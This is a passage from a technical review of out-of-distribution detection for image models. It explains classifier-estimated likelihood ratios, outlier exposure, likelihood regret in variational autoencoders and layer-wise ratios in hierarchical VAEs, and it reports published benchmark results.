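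The local model has its own setting, the horizon. As the horizon grows, the local model approaches the full one and the score approaches a constant. On Fashion-MNIST, widening the horizon from one pixel to five lowered the local model's negative log-likelihood from 3.17 to 2.88 bits per dimension, close to the full model's 2.78. On MNIST, the same local models' negative log-likelihood was lowest at a horizon of two and then rose slightly, which suggests that the wider models had begun to learn features specific to clothing.

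Zhang and colleagues left out CIFAR-100 as an out-of-distribution test set for CIFAR-10 because the two share some classes, so their results cover only images from clearly different domains.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

A classifier's log-odds can stand in for the ratio score, as in the test by Ren and colleagues. To see why, suppose a training set contains equal numbers of examples from p and r. Near a given x, the share of examples that come from p is

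P(in | x) = p(x) / (p(x) + r(x))

Suppose a classifier is trained on equal numbers of familiar and reference examples. If p(x) is 0.03 and r(x) is 0.01, three in four examples near x are familiar, and the classifier minimizes its cross-entropy loss there by giving "familiar" a probability of 0.75. Its odds are then 0.75/0.25 = 3, which equals p(x)/r(x). Unequal numbers of examples multiply the odds by a constant, which doesn't change how inputs are ranked.

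Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, built detectors this way without training a generative model. They compared two sets of reference images. The first contained random crops of the training images, enlarged to full size, which were meant to keep local features but lose the overall arrangement. The second contained 300,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, excluding images in CIFAR classes. They added the in-distribution training images to both sets so that the reference covered familiar inputs too. This doesn't change the ideal ranking, because p/(p + r) rises whenever p/r does.

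If the two samples hardly overlap, the classifier can separate them almost perfectly by some trivial feature and learns little about the size of the ratio. This problem is known as the density chasm. The reference may also assign zero probability to a test image, which leaves the ratio undefined. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the same Gaussian noise to both samples. The noise spreads the reference distribution over every possible image, and because both samples contain it, the classifier can't separate them just by detecting it. This made the AUROC higher and more stable during training. In Ren and colleagues' classifier experiment on images, only the reference images had random pixels, and the classifier did no better than guessing.

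The choice of reference made a large difference. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, both references gave an AUROC of 0.98 on SVHN. On the other OOD datasets, the results were:

| OOD data | Enlarged crops | Varied images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.547 | 0.859 |
| CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 |
| LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |

Zhang and colleagues suspect that enlarged crops represent local image features poorly. For example, learning to detect the blur from enlargement would not help a classifier reject a sharp picture of a bedroom.

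With varied images, the classifier did much better on CIFAR-100 than the ratio of two generative models, which had an AUROC of at most 0.668. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods used different selections from the collection. But Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained a classifier against the collection and found a similar advantage, with an AUROC of 0.89 on CIFAR-100.

### What outlier exposure estimates

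Training a detector on unrelated examples is called outlier exposure, after *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich. They applied it to both generative models and classifiers. For a PixelCNN++, the extra training penalizes the model unless the log-likelihood of an in-distribution image exceeds that of an outlier by a set margin. The detector then uses the likelihood alone. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, this gave an AUROC of 0.758 on SVHN and 0.685 on CIFAR-100.

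Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the margin with a loss that treats the log-likelihood ratio as the output of a classifier. This raised the AUROC of Glow's plain likelihood from 0.088 to 0.955 on SVHN and from 0.517 to 0.849 on CIFAR-100. The likelihood ratio reached 0.986 on SVHN and 0.845 on CIFAR-100. Training this way builds much of the comparison with the reference into the model's own likelihood, so subtracting the reference log-likelihood adds less.

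For a classifier with K classes, outlier exposure adds a loss that rewards equal probabilities for all classes on the outliers. The detector's score is the probability of the top class. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived what this score becomes in a perfectly trained network:

score(x) = P(in | x) × (c(x) − 1/K) + 1/K

Here c(x) is the highest class probability that an ideal classifier of familiar images would give, and P(in | x) is the probability from the previous subsection. The score combines the likelihood ratio with the classifier's confidence. With ten classes, an image with P(in | x) = 0.9 and c(x) = 0.95 scores 0.865. If the classes are equally probable, c(x) is 0.1 and the score is 0.1, however high P(in | x) is.

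Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a classifier that identifies which country issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so the classifier gives all countries equal probability when it sees a photograph of that side. If the training outliers are poker chips, the classifier learns to give all countries equal probability for them too, and the score can't distinguish the shared side of a coin from a poker chip. A classifier trained only to separate coins from chips could tell them apart.

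In their experiments, however, the class information often helped. They trained detectors on CIFAR-10 with OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, as the outliers. The creators of 80 Million Tiny Images had by then withdrawn it because it contained offensive images. The table gives the share of OOD images that each detector wrongly accepted at a true positive rate of 95%:

| Detector | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Held-out OpenImages |
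|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, no outliers | 48% | 60% | 64% |
| Classifier of familiar images against outliers | 6% | 84% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 10% | 54% | 3% |

The second detector estimates the likelihood ratio against OpenImages and solves that task almost perfectly. Yet it accepts more CIFAR-100 images than a classifier trained without outliers does. One possible reason is that the CIFAR datasets come from the same original collection, while Bitterwolf and colleagues shrank the OpenImages photographs to 32 × 32 pixels from larger ones. A network could tell CIFAR from OpenImages by traces of the resizing and then accept anything that looks like a CIFAR image. Estimating the ratio more accurately wouldn't fix this, because the problem is the choice of reference distribution.

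### Unknown objects on the road

Self-driving cars need to detect which part of an image is unfamiliar, so the detector in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, produces a likelihood ratio for every pixel of a street scene. The in-distribution data are features from Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs. For the reference, the researchers cut objects out of COCO, a general photo collection, and pasted them into the street scenes at random positions. A small classifier learns to separate the two using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision network that is left unchanged.

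Pasted objects are a poor imitation of what might turn up on a road, and an ordinary classifier can give extreme ratios for features unlike any in its training data. Hölle and colleagues therefore use an evidential classifier, which outputs an amount of evidence a for "familiar" and b for "unknown". The score is

log [(a + 1) / (b + 1)]

With a = 99 and b = 0, the ratio is 100. With no evidence either way, it is 1, so the classifier favors neither answer. Training penalizes evidence for the wrong answer.

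They demonstrate the difference on two Gaussians with variance 1, the familiar distribution with mean −0.4 and the reference with mean 0.4. Far from both means, the ordinary classifier is confident and the evidential one is not. Confidence is correct here, because the exact log-ratio is −0.8x, so at x = 6 the reference density is about 120 times the familiar one. The evidential classifier estimates this ratio less accurately, and its caution is useful only if real OOD data may differ from the reference, as they do on the road.

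A false positive here is a familiar pixel that the detector wrongly flags as unknown. When the detectors caught 95% of unknown pixels, the evidential classifier lowered the average false positive rate over five benchmarks from 4.41% to 2.50%. The largest improvement, from 6.63% to 1.20%, came on a set of real obstacles such as boxes and pallets, which differ considerably from the pasted objects. The detector tends to miss parts of trailers and the tyres of unknown vehicles, because similar parts appear on the known vehicles in Cityscapes.

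### The references compared

| Reference | Extra data needed | What it cancels | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| File compressor | None | How easily an image compresses | Near chance on CIFAR-100 with PixelCNN++; results vary with the compressor |
| Generative model of varied images | A large image collection | Patterns common to most images, and habits of the shared architecture | Weak between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100; can fail if the architectures differ |
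| Local model | None | What neighbouring pixels predict | Score becomes constant as the horizon grows; no test on CIFAR-100 |
| Varied images, with a classifier | A large image collection | Features that the two samples share | With OpenImages, accepted 84% of CIFAR-100 images |
| Pasted objects, with a classifier | Cut-out objects | Features that known and pasted objects share | Misses familiar parts of unknown objects |

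## What does likelihood regret measure in a variational autoencoder?

Likelihood regret requires only a single variational autoencoder (VAE), whereas the references in the previous section all require something besides the model under test, such as a compressor, a second network or an extra collection of images. It compares the VAE's evidence lower bound (ELBO) for an input under two latent distributions, the one the encoder proposes and one fitted to that input alone. Xiao, Yan and Amit (2020), who introduced the score in *Likelihood Regret*, take a large difference as a sign that the input is OOD.

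### The bound and its gap

To generate an image, a VAE first draws a vector z of latent values from a fixed prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. The decoder then turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). For greyscale images, the decoder can output 256 probabilities for each pixel, one per brightness level.

The probability of an image x under the whole model is the average of p(x|z) over all z from the prior. Estimating this average by drawing random z is impractical, because almost every z decodes to something unlike x and contributes next to nothing. It would help to know which z could have produced x. Bayes' rule gives their distribution, the true posterior:

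p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

But this formula contains p(x), the unknown quantity, so the encoder supplies an approximate posterior, q(z|x), instead. This is usually a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each latent value, which the encoder computes from x in one pass.

The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood follows from Bayes' rule. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every z,

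log p(x) = log p(x|z) + log p(z) − log p(z|x)

The left side doesn't depend on z, so it stays the same when we average the right side over z drawn from q(z|x). Adding and subtracting log q(z|x) splits that average in two:

log p(x) = average of [log p(x|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x)] + average of [log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]

The first average is the ELBO. The second is the KL divergence from the approximate posterior to the true one, so

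log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The ELBO is a lower bound on log p(x) because a KL divergence is never negative. The ELBO equals log p(x) only if the encoder's distribution matches the true posterior.

Grouping the terms of the ELBO differently shows what training rewards:

ELBO(q) = average of log p(x|z) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is high when the decoder reconstructs x well from the latent values. The second penalizes latent values that are improbable under the prior. Neither term contains p(x) or the true posterior, so a computer can estimate both.

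### Why earlier corrections failed on VAEs

Ren and colleagues developed the background-model ratio on autoregressive models, and Serrà and colleagues tested their compression score on Glow and PixelCNN++. Xiao and colleagues found that both methods could fail badly on a VAE. With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the background-model ratio had an AUROC of 0.265 on SVHN. The compression score, computed from PNG file sizes, had an AUROC of 0.032 on random noise, so it nearly always ranked noise as more familiar than photographs.

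VAE likelihoods vary much less between datasets than those of PixelCNN or Glow. Salehi and colleagues suggest this is because PixelCNN and Glow work at the level of pixels, whereas a VAE has to compress the image into a small set of latent values and ignores some of the information.

The small range can explain the result on noise. Noise barely compresses, so the compression score detects it only if the model gives it a likelihood low enough to outweigh the large file size. Glow does, assigning noise 15.8 bits per dimension, nearly double the 8 bits needed to store the raw pixel values. If a VAE's likelihood drops much less on noise, the file size dominates the score and noise scores as in-distribution.

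### Refitting the encoder to one image

To compute likelihood regret, a detector first runs a test image through the trained VAE and records the ELBO. It then freezes the decoder and continues training a copy of the encoder on that one image, so that the ELBO rises. Alternatively, it can leave the encoder network alone and adjust the latent mean and variance directly. If q\* is the best latent distribution that the refit can find, the score is

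regret(x) = ELBO(q\*) − ELBO(q)

The detector then discards the refitted encoder and starts from the original one for the next image. High regret marks an image as OOD, so the AUROCs below use negative regret as the familiarity score.

Xiao and colleagues trained a VAE on Fashion-MNIST and obtained an AUROC of 0.988 with MNIST as the OOD data. When the VAE was trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.875 on SVHN but only about 0.7 on LSUN and CelebA. Likelihood regret thus corrected the best-known reversals, but other unfamiliar photographs remained hard to detect.

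The main practical drawback of likelihood regret is that it is slow, because it requires a separate optimization for every input. In *Robust outlier detection by de-biasing VAE likelihoods*, Chauhan, Mohan U and colleagues (2021) ran Xiao and colleagues' code with 100 rounds of retraining per image. Their own method, which needs only one pass through the VAE, was 50 to 100 times faster.

Xiao and colleagues presented *Likelihood Regret* (2020) at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The meta-review was positive overall but noted that the paper gave no analysis of why the method might work or when it might not.

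### What remains after log p(x) cancels

An image's marginal likelihood, p(x), depends only on the prior and the decoder, so refitting the posterior to that image doesn't change it. A common reading of regret is that it compares the image's likelihood under the refitted posterior with p(x). Salehi and colleagues similarly describe it as the difference between the trained model and an "ideal model" that maximizes the likelihood of the single image. Both descriptions incorrectly suggest that the refit changes the image's probability under the model.

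Applying the identity for log p(x) to both bounds gives

ELBO(q\*) = log p(x) − KL(q\* ‖ p(z|x))

ELBO(q) = log p(x) − KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

When we subtract the second line from the first, log p(x) cancels:

regret(x) = KL(q ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q\* ‖ p(z|x))

Likelihood regret measures how much worse the encoder's posterior for an image is than the best posterior of the same form. This is an error of the encoder, and it can be high or low whatever the image's likelihood.

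*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) had already named this quantity the amortization gap, because an encoder spreads the work of finding posteriors across the whole dataset instead of repeating it for each image. The paper calls the remaining term, KL(q\* ‖ p(z|x)), the approximation gap. This gap arises when the true posterior has a shape that q cannot take, such as two separate peaks when q must be a single Gaussian. Refitting cannot reduce it, and regret doesn't include it.

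*A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) recommends optimizing the latent distribution for each data point to reduce the amortization gap. One version starts from the encoder's output and improves it step by step. Likelihood regret does the same and uses the size of the improvement as its score.

Likelihood regret works only if the decoder stays frozen during the refit. In an ablation, Xiao and colleagues let the refit change the decoder as well, and the score stopped working as a detector, likely because a decoder can memorize a single image. If each refit memorized its image perfectly, it would give that image a probability of one, and the refitted log-likelihood would be zero for every image, familiar or not. Minus regret would then equal the original ELBO, so the detector would rank images by their plain VAE likelihood, including all its reversals. Comparing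 each image with a truly ideal model for that image would have the same result.

Minus regret can still be written as a likelihood ratio score, with the refitted bound as log r(x). Because that bound never exceeds log p(x), its exponential sums to at most one over all images and can be rescaled into a distribution, as with a compressor's file lengths. But both terms approximate the same model's likelihood, so the reference isn't a model of where OOD data might come from.

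### A model with one latent value

A small VAE illustrates the difference between encoder error and improbability. Its prior on z is N(0, 1), and its decoder produces x from N(z, 1). Familiar inputs then follow N(0, 2), and the true posterior for an input x is N(x/2, 1/2).

Suppose that the encoder has the right variance and outputs the right mean, x/2, up to a maximum of 1. It makes no error for any x up to 2, which covers about 92% of familiar inputs. Above that, its mean is too low. For two Gaussians with variance 1/2, the KL divergence is the squared difference between their means, so the regret is easy to compute. (The best Gaussian here is the true posterior itself, so there is no approximation gap.)

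| Input x | True posterior mean | Encoder's mean | log p(x) | Encoder's ELBO | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.52 | −1.52 | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | −10.27 | −14.27 | 4 |
| −6 | −3 | −3 | −10.27 | −10.27 | 0 |

At x = 6, moving the latent mean from 1 to 3 improves the reconstruction term by 8 nats. It also moves the latent distribution further from the prior, which lowers the bound by 4 nats, so the net rise is 4 nats. A regret detector would correctly flag this input and accept x = 1.

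But the detector would also accept x = −6, which is exactly as improbable as x = 6, because the encoder extrapolates correctly in that direction and refitting would not improve it. A better encoder, with no cap, would have zero regret everywhere, so the detector would give every input the same score, while plain likelihood would still flag both 6 and −6.

The method therefore depends on the encoder handling unfamiliar images worse than familiar ones. This is plausible because the encoder is trained only on familiar images. But the training objective doesn't guarantee it, and the encoder may generalize well to some kinds of unfamiliar data.

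### Encoder error on familiar images

Cremer and colleagues measured the gaps on training images, before anyone used them for OOD detection. They refitted a separate mean and variance to each image, starting from the prior and continuing until the bound had stopped improving. They estimated log p(x) with slower and more accurate methods. These are the average results in nats for VAEs with Gaussian posteriors, each on its own training data:

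| Training data | log p(x) | Refitted bound | Encoder's bound | Approximation gap | Amortization gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −89.80 | −91.23 | −92.57 | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Fashion-MNIST | −97.47 | −100.53 | −104.75 | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| CIFAR-10, one bit per colour value | −816.9 | −831.65 | −869.12 | 14.75 | 37.47 |

The last column is what likelihood regret would be if the refit found the best Gaussian. Even on the encoder's training images, it is far from zero, and it is much larger on photographs than on digits. The models differ between rows, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data, but it suggests that complex images are harder to encode well. If so, simple OOD images could have low regret for much the same reason that they have high likelihood, and cancelling log p(x) would not remove this advantage.

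The gap also depends strongly on the encoder's design. On Fashion-MNIST, it fell from 4.22 to 3.09 nats when the encoder had 500 hidden units per layer instead of 200. In a more direct test, Cremer and colleagues kept one decoder trained on MNIST and fitted new encoders to it. With an encoder that had no hidden layers, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats. Giving the encoder a more flexible posterior, built from RealNVP-style transformations, reduced the gap to 12.86 nats. Because the decoder was fixed, log p(x) stayed the same, averaging −84.70 nats. Two VAEs that assign the same probability to every image can therefore give very different regrets.

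*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) proposes restricting the encoder for reasons unrelated to OOD detection. It argues that an encoder with too much capacity generalizes poorly, and that restricting it can keep both the encoder and the decoder from overfitting. This would also change regret, but the quality of the generated images doesn't show whether the change would help or hurt OOD detection.

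Designers should set the threshold for likelihood regret on held-out data, because the encoder can overfit to the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, Cremer and colleagues found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they compared. The approximation gap was about the same on training and held-out images, so the difference came from the encoder. This overfitting will make regret higher on new in-distribution images than on the training images, so a threshold set on training images will raise too many false alarms.

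The measured regret also depends on the number of refitting steps. Cremer and colleagues continued until the bound had stopped improving for 1,000 steps, but a practical detector stops much earlier. After a short refit, the measured regret may be well below the true gap, and it also reflects how quickly the optimizer improves the bound for each image.

### More samples, less regret

The cancellation leads to a testable prediction. A VAE's bound becomes tighter if, instead of scoring one z at a time, it averages the scores of several before taking the logarithm. For k values z₁, …, z_k drawn from q(z|x), this importance-weighted bound is

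log p(x) ≥ average of log [(1/k) × sum of p(x|zᵢ) p(zᵢ) / q(zᵢ|x)]

With k = 1, the importance-weighted bound is the ordinary ELBO. As k grows, the bound approaches log p(x), even if the encoder's posterior is inaccurate, because dividing by q(zᵢ|x) corrects for sampling from the wrong distribution.

In the example with one latent value, the encoder's bound at x = 6 is 4 nats below log p(x) with one sample and about 2.9 nats below it with two. The refitted bound equals log p(x) in both cases, so regret falls from 4 nats to about 2.9. With enough samples, both bounds approach log p(x), so regret should approach zero for every input.

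Likelihood regret loses its signal with more samples, because the signal is the error in the likelihood estimate that the extra samples remove. A score based on log p(x) should instead become more accurate, since more samples improve that estimate.

### A one-pass correction

Chauhan and colleagues tested likelihood regret on nine image datasets, four greyscale and five in colour, and compared it with their own correction for VAEs. Their starting point was that two perfectly reconstructed images can still receive different likelihoods. The simplest case is a decoder that treats each pixel as a coin toss, with the brightness x between 0 and 1 as the target. A perfectly reconstructed pixel then contributes

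x log x + (1 − x) log(1 − x)

to the log-likelihood. This is 0 for a black or white pixel and −0.69 nats for a mid-grey one. A uniformly grey image of 32 × 32 pixels would therefore score 710 nats below a black one even if the VAE reconstructed both without error.

The correction subtracts the log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction from the VAE's log-likelihood. Like regret, it compares the VAE's result on an image with a better result for the same image. But it includes any failure of the decoder to produce the image, which regret leaves out because it keeps the decoder fixed. The correction also needs no optimization for each test image, because the designer can compute the log-likelihood of a perfect reconstruction for every pixel value in advance.

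Chauhan and colleagues also stretched the contrast of every image by setting the 5th percentile of its pixel values to 0 and the 95th to 1. This proved essential on colour images. With CelebA as in-distribution data, the two steps together raised the AUROC on the four real OOD datasets from 0.47–0.79 to 0.85–0.88. Likelihood regret did better on SVHN, but the correction had the higher average.

With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the corrected likelihood had AUROCs from 0.37 to 0.66 on real images, and most competing scores also did poorly. Chauhan and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10's ten classes were too varied, so they trained separate VAEs on its aeroplanes, ships, frogs and deer. The average AUROC rose by 0.06 to 0.20, which supports their explanation, though the results remained below those for datasets of faces or cars.

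They attribute part of the difficulty to the decoder having to reconstruct each pixel in its place. Faces in CelebA are always near the centre, whereas objects in CIFAR-10 appear in many positions. When they shifted traffic signs, turned faces upside down or rotated cars by 90 degrees, VAEs trained on the originals gave the altered images lower likelihoods. A VAE's score can therefore depend on an object's position as well as its identity.

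Their results are also a reason not to judge a score by one difficult pair of datasets. The compression score did well with CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and SVHN as OOD, but worse with the two swapped. It also did poorly on noise with VAEs trained on SVHN, CelebA or CIFAR-10, in line with Xiao and colleagues' result. Chauhan and colleagues suggest that a method can do well on the standard pair by overcorrecting the likelihood of SVHN images.

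### The benchmark in *Resultant*

Li and colleagues compared likelihood regret with other scores on five pairs where plain VAE likelihood is worse than guessing and on the same pairs with the datasets swapped. All the scores below use VAEs with the same basic design, and the AUROCs are averages over five runs:

| In-distribution and OOD data | Likelihood | Background ratio | PNG correction | Regret | Resultant |
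|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | 0.249 | 0.298 | 0.757 | 0.855 | 0.945 |
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | 0.235 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.967 | 0.992 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-10 | 0.278 | 0.678 | 0.759 | 0.705 | 0.756 |
| CelebA and CIFAR-100 | 0.331 | 0.677 | 0.753 | 0.677 | 0.755 |
| CIFAR-100 and SVHN | 0.077 | 0.246 | 0.732 | 0.349 | 0.883 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-10 | 0.999 | 0.979 | 0.993 | 0.948 | 0.999 |
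| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-10 and CelebA | 0.572 | 0.703 | 0.507 | 0.616 | 0.712 |
| CIFAR-100 and CelebA | 0.582 | 0.647 | 0.499 | 0.528 | 0.748 |
| SVHN and CIFAR-100 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.931 | 0.999 |

On the two standard pairs, likelihood regret scored close to its original results, with 0.855 compared with the original 0.875 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and 0.967 compared with 0.988 for Fashion-MNIST and MNIST. The background ratio again failed on a CIFAR-10 VAE.

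Regret did much worse when CIFAR-100 replaced CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data. Its AUROC on SVHN fell to 0.349, so SVHN's house numbers usually had lower regret than CIFAR-100's photographs. The two CIFAR datasets look very similar, so the images alone can't easily explain the drop. It may come from differences between the trained VAEs, since regret depends on how each encoder extrapolates. The PNG correction depends less on the encoder, and its AUROC fell only from 0.757 to 0.732.

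Li and colleagues explain regret's gains and losses by applying their condition for when subtraction helps, replacing the background model's log-likelihood with the refitted bound. Where plain likelihood shows the reversal, they expect refitting to raise the bound of OOD images further, so subtracting it corrects in the right direction. Where plain likelihood ranks the two sources correctly, the refitted bound may still be higher for the in-distribution data, and subtracting it does harm. This fits the losses with SVHN as in-distribution data, where the AUROC fell from 0.999 to 0.948 and 0.931. The explanation doesn't show that a correction in the right direction will be large enough, and with CIFAR-100 and SVHN it was too small.

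Their own score, Resultant, also starts from the ELBO but changes two other parts of it. The first is the prior. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with data in two clusters, centred at (3, 3) and (−3, −3), and a VAE with one latent value. The encoder maps the clusters to two groups of latent values, but the prior peaks at zero, between them. An unfamiliar point halfway between the clusters therefore gets latent values that are highly probable under the prior. Resultant replaces the prior with a distribution fitted, after training, to the latent values of the training images, which makes such a point less likely.

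The second change is a correction for complexity, which compares the number of components an image needs for a reconstruction of fixed quality with a typical number for the training data. If the typical number is 20, an image that needs 20 gets the full correction of 1, and an image that needs 10 or 30 gets 0.5. Li and colleagues then rescale the correction to the size of the log-likelihood. The PNG correction, by contrast, keeps increasing with file size. This difference matters for random noise, which Resultant detected with an AUROC of 0.993 using a VAE trained on CIFAR-10.

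Neither change is enough alone. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the new prior had an AUROC of 0.897 and the complexity correction had 0.341. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the new prior had 0.396 and the correction had 0.878. Together they matched or beat every other score in the table on all but one of the ten pairs, without refitting anything at test time. None of these pairs is a near-OOD test such as CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and CelebA as OOD data, Resultant's AUROC was only 0.712.

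## How do variational autoencoders with several layers use likelihood ratios?

Likelihood regret measures how much better an encoder could have described an image. A VAE with several layers of latent variables also makes it possible to measure how much worse the description becomes when the model fills in the fine detail itself. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues, 2021) turns this second measurement into an OOD score that needs one trained model and no refitting.

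### Detail below, content above

A hierarchical VAE generates an image from the top layer down. It draws a small vector z_L from a standard Gaussian, uses that to draw the next layer, and continues down to z₁, from which the decoder produces the image. The distribution of the lower layers given the higher ones is the model's conditional prior. In the basic version, the encoder works upward, computing z₁ from the image, z₂ from z₁, and so on.

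The low layers tend to carry texture and detail, and the high layers content, although nothing in the training objective assigns them these roles. Havtorn and colleagues checked this by replacing the low layers of a face model with draws from the conditional prior. As they replaced more layers, a person's sunglasses turned into ordinary glasses and then disappeared, and a long-haired man became a long-haired woman.

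A model trained on clothing reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothing when every layer was inferred from the input. As more of the low layers came from the conditional prior instead, the reconstructed digits looked more like clothing. Havtorn and colleagues also fed the same images to a clothing model and a digit model, and found that the two models' features correlated strongly in the early layers and less in the later ones. Schirrmeister and colleagues found a similar overlap in the local patterns their flows learned.

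The ordinary bound mostly reflects the low layers. Its KL term sums contributions from all latent values, and in the greyscale model 1,568 of the 1,592 values belong to the lowest layer and eight to the top layer.

### A bound that redraws the low layers

The ordinary evidence lower bound (ELBO), L, is the average of log [p(x|z) p(z) / q(z|x)] when the latent variables z in every layer are sampled from the encoder.

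Now split z into the lowest k layers, z≤k, and the rest, z>k. The encoder supplies only z>k, and the model draws z≤k from its conditional prior p(z≤k|z>k). The result is still a lower bound on log p(x) if the formula divides by the density that produced the latent values, which is now p(z≤k|z>k) q(z>k|x). The factor p(z≤k|z>k) is also part of p(z), so it cancels:

L>k = average of log [p(x|z) p(z>k) / q(z>k|x)]

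With k = 0, this is the ordinary bound. The layer-wise ratio is

ratio_k(x) = L − L>k

A high value points to OOD data, so the AUROCs below use its negative as the familiarity score.

### What remains after subtraction

Each bound equals log p(x) minus the KL divergence from its latent distribution to the true posterior. As in likelihood regret, subtracting one bound from the other therefore cancels log p(x) and leaves

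ratio_k(x) = KL(p(z≤k|z>k) q(z>k|x) ‖ p(z|x)) − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

The first divergence is large when the details the model fills in do not fit the image. The second is the encoder's error. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with An Adaptive Likelihood Ratio on Informative Hierarchical VAE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the encoder is accurate, the ratio is roughly the divergence from the details the model predicts from the content to the details the encoder infers from the image. For example, the top layers of a model trained on clothing were probably never trained to represent a seven. They encode it as some garment, and the model predicts that garment's details, which do not match the image.

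Unlike likelihood regret, this score does not fall to zero when the encoder is perfect. It also improves when the ordinary bound uses many importance samples, because the encoder's error then shrinks towards zero and only the first divergence remains. This works because Havtorn and colleagues tighten only the ordinary bound. Tightening both bounds would shrink the ratio towards zero, as happens with likelihood regret.

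An invented model of two-pixel images shows what the ratio detects and what it misses. The top layer holds one value, the overall brightness, drawn from N(0, 9). The lower layer gives each pixel its own brightness, with variance 1 around the overall one, and the decoder adds noise with variance 0.1. Familiar images therefore have two similar pixels. With an exact encoder and k = 1:

| Image | log p(x) | Layer-wise ratio |
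|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | −3.91 | 14.8 |
| (12.5, 12.5) | −11.54 | 17.0 |
| (3, −3) | −11.54 | 94.1 |

The last two images are equally improbable. The ratio flags (3, −3), whose pixels don't match any single brightness, but accepts (12.5, 12.5), which scores slightly below the average of 17.6 for familiar images. The accepted image's brightness is about four standard deviations from the mean, but its details are what that brightness predicts. The method therefore relies on the top layers being unable to represent unfamiliar content correctly.

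The score also relies on OOD data differing from the training data in content, so Havtorn and colleagues expect it to fail when only low-level statistics differ. For such cases, they suggest a complementary bound that resamples the top layers instead of the bottom ones, but they did not test it.

### Results, and the choice of k

Havtorn and colleagues trained a three-layer model on Fashion-MNIST and tested it on MNIST. The AUROC was 0.268 for the ordinary bound, 0.964 for the ratio and 0.984 for the ratio with 250 importance samples. The second bound alone reached only 0.712, so the subtraction matters. On handwritten Japanese characters, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.690 to 0.974.

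For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ratio raised the AUROC of a similar model from 0.083 to 0.811. Serrà and colleagues' compression score reached 0.833 on the same model. A ten-layer model called BIVA, whose encoder passes information both up and down, reached 0.891 with the ratio, close to the 0.875 that Xiao and colleagues reported for likelihood regret.

These figures depend on k, and Havtorn and colleagues reported the k with the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset. Their average costs in bits per dimension show how much this can matter:

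| Training data and test images | Ordinary | Bound, k = 1 | Bound, k = 2 | Ratio, k = 1 | Ratio, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST: held-out clothing | 0.420 | 0.476 | 0.579 | 0.056 | 0.159 |
| Fashion-MNIST: digits (OOD) | 0.317 | 0.601 | 0.881 | 0.284 | 0.564 |
| CIFAR-10: held-out photographs | 3.74 | 17.8 | 54.3 | 14.1 | 50.6 |
| CIFAR-10: house numbers (OOD) | 2.62 | 10.2 | 64.0 | 7.6 | 61.4 |

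The greyscale figures are low because the model treats each pixel as black or white. With clothing as the training data, both values of k give digits the higher average ratio. With photographs, k = 1 gives house numbers the lower average ratio, so choosing k = 1 would still leave a reversal. Redrawing only the lowest layer apparently leaves enough information in the second layer to reconstruct a house number.

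For practical use, Havtorn and colleagues propose computing the ratio for every k and flagging an input if any value differs significantly from those of held-out in-distribution data. This needs no OOD examples, but the published AUROCs come from a different procedure.

### Weighting the layers

Li and colleagues aimed to remove the choice of k and to prevent posterior collapse, in which the top layers of a hierarchical VAE stop carrying information about the input. This can happen because the low layers already reconstruct the input well and the KL term penalizes any further information. In a five-layer model trained on clothing, the top two layers had collapsed so far that their reconstructions were nearly the same for every input, mostly T-shirts. Details sampled from such layers fit familiar images as badly as unfamiliar ones.

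Their remedy replaces the usual reconstruction term in the training objective with the average of L reconstruction terms, where L is now the number of layers. The first term takes every layer from the encoder, the next redraws the lowest layer, and so on until only the top layer comes from the encoder. The top layer must then carry enough information to reconstruct the image by itself.

The adaptive score adds up the increases in the ratio from one k to the next, each with a weight:

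adaptive ratio = sum over k of w_k × (ratio_k − ratio_k−1)

w_k = log p(x|z>k) / log p(x|z>k−1)

If all weights were 1, the sum would equal the ratio for the largest k. Suppose an image's reconstruction log-likelihood is −100 with all layers, −110 without the lowest layer and −330 without the lowest two. The weights are then 1.1 and 3, so the step at which the reconstruction worsens most gets the larger weight.

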